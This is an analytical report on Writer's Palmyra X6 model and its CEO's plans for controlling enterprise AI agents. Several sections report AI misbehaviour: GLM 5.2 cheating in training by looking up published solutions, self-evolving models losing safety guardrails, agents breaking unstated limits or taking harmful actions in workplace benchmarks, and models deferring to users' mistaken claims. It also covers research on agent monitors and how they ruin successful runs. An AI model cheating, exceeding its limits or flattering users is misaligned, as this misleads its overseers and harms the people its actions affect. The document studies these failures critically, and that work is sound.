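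Writer did control a small part of the training. Du and colleagues took tasks from Writer's experts and outside test suites, and had models work through them with software tools. A model acting as judge scored each attempt three times, and a filter removed attempts that copied from a demonstration. About 650 examples probably remained, since a stricter filter kept 37 percent, or 240. Writer can trace each example's source, and none contains customer data, but the examples are a tiny addition to whatever data Z.ai used.

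Writer also designed the training to change GLM 5.2 as little as possible. In simplified form, the training minimised this quantity:

loss = error on Writer's examples + 0.1 × distance from GLM 5.2

The second term penalises X6 for drifting from the original model, so that it learns to use tools without losing other abilities. As a result, X6 probably also keeps many of GLM 5.2's faults, possibly including a tendency to cheat. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM 5.2 took shortcuts during training more often than its predecessor, such as looking up published solutions, and Z.ai had to block the attempts.

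A vendor that can't inspect a model's training data can still test how the model behaves, and Writer did a good deal of this. Du and colleagues used 556 sets of matched prompts that differed only in political side or demographic group. They found no robust difference in quality between opposing political positions in English. On 29 contested questions from a Washington Post test, X6 presented both sides 80 percent of the time, more than any other model they tried. These results address part of the concern about a Chinese model, but Du and colleagues also found that X6's behaviour on political topics varied by language, and an international company would want to know more about that.

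The safety results show how little the post-training changed. On 500 prompts that experts wrote to draw out dangerous answers, GLM 5.2 scored 58.4 out of 100 for safety and X6 scored 55.4. X6's score rose to 67.0 only when Writer added its standard system message, a set of instructions that its service inserts automatically. Writer didn't give GLM 5.2 such a message, so the comparison doesn't show that X6 is the safer model. Du and colleagues sensibly concluded that safety depends on the whole system.

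Writer still controls hosting after the change. Running an open-weight model doesn't send anything to the company that trained it, as Ofonagoro also points out about GLM 5.2 in *A New, Cheaper Chinese AI Model Puts New Pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic*. VentureBeat's *Writer says its new Palmyra X6 model cuts AI agent costs* reports that Writer runs X6 entirely on American infrastructure. Writer can therefore still promise customers where their data will stay and for how long. But any competent company that hosts an open-weight model can promise the same, so this was never a strong reason for Writer to train its own.

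Writer originally intended customers to be able to run the model in their own cloud, but that has also become harder. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) gives the full size of GLM 5.2 as 1.51 terabytes. Writer has made a compressed version of X6, but even that needs a lot of expensive hardware.

Writer's headline result for X6 is an average of 0.87 out of 1 across nine internal evaluations, against 0.86 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Writer designed the evaluations around its customers' work and trained X6 to do well on the same capabilities. A gap of 0.01 is best read as a tie. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Writer's own researchers, treated a gap three times as large on a set of 22 tasks as no real difference. The comparison also left out Claude Fable 5, which was already well ahead of Opus 4.8 on an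 independent test of business documents that summer. The major labs have released newer models since.

The price comparison is even less reliable. Writer charges $2 per million tokens that X6 reads and $8 per million that it writes. Writer listed Opus 4.8 at $15 and $75, and *Writer launches Palmyra X6 to cut enterprise AI costs* (Lagonsin, 2026) repeated those figures. SiliconANGLE gave $3 and $15, which is what Writer listed for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. Willison, comparing prices for a different purpose two months earlier, gave $5 and $25, which is probably right. At those prices, a job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $2.80 with X6 and $7.50 with Opus 4.8, a saving of 63 percent. With Writer's figures for Opus 4.8, the saving would be 88 percent.

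Writer's decision to open Writer Agent to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is hard to reconcile with Habib's statement that only Writer's models were "enterprise grade". Ali and colleagues place control in the harness rather than the model. The harness chooses which documents and tools a model gets and records each step, which creates an audit trail whichever model is running. Many guardrails can reasonably go there, but the harness doesn't establish what a model was trained on or where a customer's text goes. A bank that lets its staff choose a Claude model in Writer Agent needs answers on both from Anthropic and its cloud provider as well as from Writer.

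## Can companies hand work to AI agents and stay in control?

Habib wants companies to hand whole processes to AI agents, and she says people can stay in control of them. The best agents now rarely do damage on simple office tasks, but they still break limits that nobody has spelled out. Writer's most ambitious idea is a model that keeps learning while customers use it, and that model did badly on the company's own safety test.

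### Models that learn while in use

In March 2025, Habib told Runtime that Writer's next innovation would be self-evolving models, "the path to super intelligence". A self-evolving model stores new information in its own memory while in use, without retraining. Habib said this would be critical for agents because the model could learn from every wrong interaction.

Habib used "superintelligence" to mean technology inside a company that knows more than any one person, whereas researchers usually mean AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. A system that could answer reliably from all of a company's files would arguably meet her definition. She said this kind of superintelligence "is controllable" and "has to be observable" to work at scale. Asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, she said it "doesn't mean God. It means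 super, super good." By February 2026 she apparently thought AGI had arrived. Web Summit's *AI isn’t failing, organisations are*, an AI-generated summary of one of her talks, describes it as "effectively present".

*Introducing self-evolving models* (AlShikh, 2024) described three mechanisms. A memory pool in each layer of the model (one of the successive steps in its calculation) stores new information and feeds it into later answers. Uncertainty scores mark the inputs least familiar to the model, so that it learns those first. A self-update process then merges the new information with the old.

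In AlShikh's example, a user asks for a product page for a new phone with "adaptive screen brightness". Because the feature is unfamiliar, the model flags the phrase, stores it while writing the page, and can use it in later conversations. But the score measures unfamiliarity, not truth, so the model could also store a mistake if the user described the phone wrongly.

AlShikh also reported a safety problem. On R-Judge, a test of how well a model recognises safety risks, self-evolving models that had learned from web data scored 21.3 percent, against 66.7 percent for "traditional methods", which he didn't define. He wrote that this suggested the models had learned to override their built-in guardrails. The scores don't show that, because a model can get worse at spotting risks without becoming more willing to cause harm. Either problem would be a good reason to withhold a model, and Writer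 kept these models from public use while it worked on guardrails for them.

Searches found no public release since then. HFS Research's *Writer's self-learning LLM highlights new emphasis on cutting the costs* mentions a trial with two customers, although AlShikh had described only internal testing. *Can Writer's Self-Evolving Models Redefine How Enterprises Deploy AI?* (Patience, 2025) says Palmyra X 004 uses the design. This is probably a mistake, because Writer had announced X 004 six weeks before AlShikh wrote that no self-evolving model was publicly available. Habib was still discussing the idea in October 2025, on the podcast Inspired with Alexa von Tobel. But Writer's list of its research, *Advancing AI for the enterprise*, runs to July 2026 and includes no later self-evolving model.

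Writer did publish a different way for models to learn from mistakes, in *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025). A model that fails a task writes down what may have gone wrong and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, the training rewards the reflection rather than the answer, so that the model gets better at diagnosing mistakes in general. This training happens before release, so the developer can test the finished model. A model that keeps learning in use could pass a safety test and later behave differently.

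Models that learn while in use would also complicate Writer's promise to Stanford not to train its models on customers' data. Habib told Runtime that self-evolving models "update their training data in real time". A bank would want to know whether its staff's questions end up in the model's memory, and who else can draw on that memory.

Independent researchers have found similar safety losses in agents that keep notes on past tasks outside the model. Writer's design puts the memory inside the model, so the comparison is only an analogy. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety could decline as memories accumulated, even in agents built on leading models. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that experience from harmless tasks alone could weaken safety, because completing tasks strengthened the agents' tendency to act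 rather than refuse. Adding examples of refusal helped, but the agents then refused too often. If the same applies to Writer's models, training them only on a company's own harmless work wouldn't necessarily fix the safety loss AlShikh saw with web data.

Memory can also make a model less accurate. In Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in to a user's mistaken claim in 1.6 percent of moral-reasoning cases when it had the whole earlier conversation, and in 40.2 percent when a commercial memory system supplied extracts instead. The extracts tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction.

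### The Agentic Compact

Habib's plan for controlling agents is the Agentic Compact, a set of six commitments for companies that use them. She introduced it in *The Agentic Compact*, an undated essay probably from 2025. She argues that existing frameworks for responsible AI were a useful start but deal with models that produce text, not agents that act. She calls applying ordinary software checklists to an agent "a category error in risk management" because those checklists assume that a system follows predictable rules.

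Suppose an agent emails the right offer to the wrong customer. Reviewing the wording wouldn't catch the mistake, and neither would a software checklist that confirms the agent had permission to send email. Habib is right that a company needs to check the action itself, but she exaggerates how little others had done. OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, from December 2023, had already proposed ways to keep agents safe and accountable.

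Writer's *The agentic AI governance playbook* explains the commitments in more detail and names the controls Writer sells for each. The table's last column gives a test a customer could devise with those controls.

| Commitment | Habib's question, in short | Writer's controls | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and containment | Could you contain a rogue agent? | Limits on data, software and delegated permissions | Order a forbidden action; time an emergency stop |
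| Transparency | Do you know why agents operate as they do? | Cited sources; a record of each agent's tools and goals | Compare the record with what the agent can really reach |
| Explainability | Can you trace an action to a business goal? | Readable logs; replays of each session | Pick 50 past actions and try to trace them |
| Observability | Do you monitor performance and business impact in real time? | Risk scores, alerts and dashboards | Stage a fault and see whether an alert appears |
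| Workforce | Are you investing in staff or only cutting costs? | Training; tools for building agents | None without a target for jobs or training |
| Human mandate | Does every action fit your values and goals? | Business performance measures | Possible for goals, but not for undefined values |

Containment and explainability are the closest to testable procedures, while the workforce commitment is only a question. Even for containment, the playbook doesn't specify how quickly an agent must stop or how many errors are acceptable, yet it requires "complete certainty" that agents will stay within their limits. Habib writes more cautiously that the aim is to start asking the right questions.

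Another limit is that the playbook's logs may record the reasons a model gave for an action, which aren't necessarily what produced it. The playbook also attributes its audit trail to Writer's control of every layer, which is harder to claim since Palmyra X6.

The playbook's most practical advice is to give agents more autonomy as they prove reliable. Early agents should assist experts or have people review their actions before those actions become final. Under the playbook, each company decides how much proof is enough.

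### How often do workplace agents cause harm?

Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, gave 24 models 690 office tasks in a simulated workplace with a calendar, an inbox, customer records, web statistics and a project board. They compared the final records with the correct ones, which also revealed harmful actions such as sending an email to the wrong person. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent of the tasks and took a harmful action in 1.9 percent, or about 13 tasks. The best agent in March 2024, built on GPT-4, took a harmful action in 26 percent.

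Some of that progress may not be real. The tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on the answers. Styles and Miller also corrected errors in the test, which alone raised GPT-4's completion rate from 49 to 57 percent. Their simulated inbox held only 500 emails, far fewer than a real one.

The rate of harmful actions varied widely between models. Mistral Small 4 took harmful actions in 44 percent of tasks. Qwen3.5 cost about a hundredth as much per task as Fable 5 but caused harm 11 times as often. Styles and Miller didn't test a Palmyra model. Habib talks about companies with fleets of agents. Even at the lowest rate, 1.9 percent, a company that gave its agents 10,000 such tasks a day would have 190 harmful actions to find and fix each day.

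Agents do worse when they have to work out the limits for themselves. *BARC-Bench* (2026) consists of 110 harmless workplace requests in which the restrictions are scattered through company records or left unstated. The safest of four model configurations, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, broke a limit at least once in five attempts on 27.3 percent of the tasks. It therefore broke a limit in between 5.5 and 27.3 percent of all attempts, depending on how often it repeated a mistake. This matters for Habib's plans because much of the knowledge of how to handle exceptions "sits in people's heads", as she told Runtime.

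Writer's own researchers found that adding a second AI to watch an agent and step in when it expects a failure can make the agent fail more often. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that was good at telling failing runs from successful ones. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering test, one model's success rate fell from 64 percent to at most 38.5 percent, because the interruptions ruined many runs that would have succeeded.

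They express the trade-off in a formula:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

A monitor changes an agent's success rate by p × r − (1 − p) × d, where p is the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, r is the share of those failures the monitor rescues, and d is the share of successes it ruins. In a pilot with simulated household chores, the agent failed 89 percent of the time, and the monitor rescued 12 percent of failures and ruined 56 percent of successes. The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had failed only 20 percent of the time and the other rates had stayed the same, the monitor would have lowered its success rate by about 42 percentage points.

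Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these rates on about 50 tasks before switching a monitor on, a more definite procedure than anything in the Compact. However, it measures finished tasks rather than harm avoided, and a bank might gladly lose several finished reports to stop one wrong payment.

### When execution is "free"

At the TED AI conference in October 2025, Habib described how she expects agents to change companies, VentureBeat reported. She said that for a century companies have treated execution (getting the work done) as scarce and expensive, and have built their hierarchies and processes to manage the people who do it. She argued that AI makes execution "programmatic, on-demand and abundant", so what companies can do is limited by how well leaders design the work. She concluded that business leaders can't delegate AI to IT, because a chief information officer can't decide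 which steps in another department's process are worth keeping.

Habib (2026) turned this into instructions in *The AI leadership reckoning is here*, a Fortune essay from February 24. She told leaders to redesign important processes around the result, remove from a job every task an agent can do, and rebuild the job around judgment and accountability. She also told them to ask what they could build "now that execution is free".

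In the Runtime interview, Habib said agents were much easier to introduce in work that nobody had done before, such as updating 20,000 websites for a hotel chain. Insurance claims, medical summaries and customer support were harder. In those fields, 5 to 15 percent of cases need a person, and those cases take up 80 to 90 percent of the work. Automating every other case would save at most a fifth of the effort, and checking the agents would use up some of that saving.

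Habib blames disappointing results on leadership and writes that "this isn't a tech failure". Leadership is probably part of the cause, but her argument makes the technology hard to fault, because she can credit AI for successes and blame failures on the people who introduced it.

### The survey behind the 42 percent

Habib opened the TED AI talk by saying that Writer had surveyed "800 Fortune 500 C-suite executives" and that 42 percent of them said AI was tearing their company apart. The 42 percent figure is accurate, but she described the sample incorrectly.

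Writer's *68% of C-suite Say AI Adoption Has Caused Division at Their Company* (2025) describes a survey of 800 American executives and 800 employees in November and December 2024. Their companies had from 100 to more than 10,000 staff, according to Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025). Only 11 percent of those surveyed worked at companies with more than 10,000 staff, while 38 percent worked at companies with fewer than 1,000. Very few of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are that small.

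Of the same executives, 97 percent also said they had benefited from AI, and 93 percent were optimistic about their company's approach to it. Many may have agreed with a strongly worded statement about tension without meaning that the company was in danger. Writer calls its survey partner, Workplace Intelligence, independent, but Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* presents Writer as a satisfied client.

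The figure rose to 54 percent in the 2026 edition, which surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees between December 2025 and January 2026 (Writer, 2026). Some of the rise may come from changes in the sample. The new edition included several European countries, and the share of respondents from companies with fewer than 1,000 staff had grown to 42 percent (Writer, *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI*, 2026). Only 23 percent of executives reported a significant return from agents.

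The questions about control are more useful. Writer found that 36 percent of executives had no plan for supervising agents, and that 35 percent weren't very confident they could "pull the plug" on a rogue one. These answers are opinions, not test results, but executives seem more likely to overstate their control than understate it.

### The first rungs of the ladder

At TED AI, Habib said of entry-level work, "The first rungs on our career ladders are indeed going away ..." She wants to replace ladders with "lattices", in which people move sideways and gain new skills, and she expects the new work to be more creative and human. In April 2026 she said that "layoffs are not a viable AI strategy".

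Many executives disagree. In Writer's 2026 survey, 69 percent said their company was making layoffs because of AI, and 60 percent planned to dismiss employees who couldn't or wouldn't use it. IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which nearly every chief executive expected AI to reduce headcount within two years. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) cites a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could take half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Clara Shih, a former Meta executive, also expects AI to displace the most junior jobs soon. She told Newton (2026), in *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, that she had left to do something about it.

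These are mostly expectations, not counts of lost jobs, and executives can be wrong about what AI will replace. Fortune's *The CEO who vowed to 'fire anyone who doesn’t use AI' admits* (2026) describes a chief executive who admitted that AI couldn't replace her assistant.

Even a company that follows Habib's advice and avoids layoffs can stop hiring beginners. Her lattice helps people who already have a job, but she doesn't explain how anyone else would get onto it. This is also a problem for employers, because most people who know how to handle exceptions presumably learned by handling ordinary cases first. According to the Web Summit summary, only 4 to 5 percent of the employees Writer trains become truly transformative designers of agents, and they often come from the lower levels of a company. Cutting entry-level jobs could eventually reduce the supply of the people Habib's plan needs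 most.

### Approvals and accountability

In the Fortune essay, Habib tells leaders to find and cut "approval theater", meaning reviews and sign-offs that pass information along without adding judgment. The Compact, meanwhile, requires a company to trace every agent's action to a business goal and to know who is accountable for it.

The two aims are compatible if the approvals really are useless, but that is hard to judge from a reviewer's record. Someone who checked Fable 5's work on WorkBench would find no harmful action in about 98 percent of tasks. That reviewer would seem to approve everything automatically, yet would still be the person who caught the harmful actions in the other 2 percent. As an agent improves, reviewing its work looks less useful.

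Habib told the TED AI audience about a wealth advisory firm whose clients wanted to know how exposed they were to a falling market. Several people, including a compliance officer who reviewed the disclosures, used to spend several days on each request, and she said agents could now assemble the answer much faster. In VentureBeat's account, she doesn't say whether the compliance officer still reads it. A log would help the firm trace how a disclosure went wrong, but the firm would have to check the disclosure before sending it to keep the error from reaching the client.

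Habib divides the work between business leaders, who "design the play", and IT, which has to "build the stadium" and "write the rule book". This gives each side the part it knows best and keeps the people who want speed from setting all the limits. But an IT department can restrict which files an agent opens more easily than it can judge whether a disclosure is misleading. The playbook addresses this better than the talk does, adding legal, compliance, operations and HR leaders to a governance council and giving each agent an "owner" responsible for its behaviour. The owner is an expert from the business, so the person who answers for an agent's mistakes may also be under pressure to cut the approvals that would catch them.
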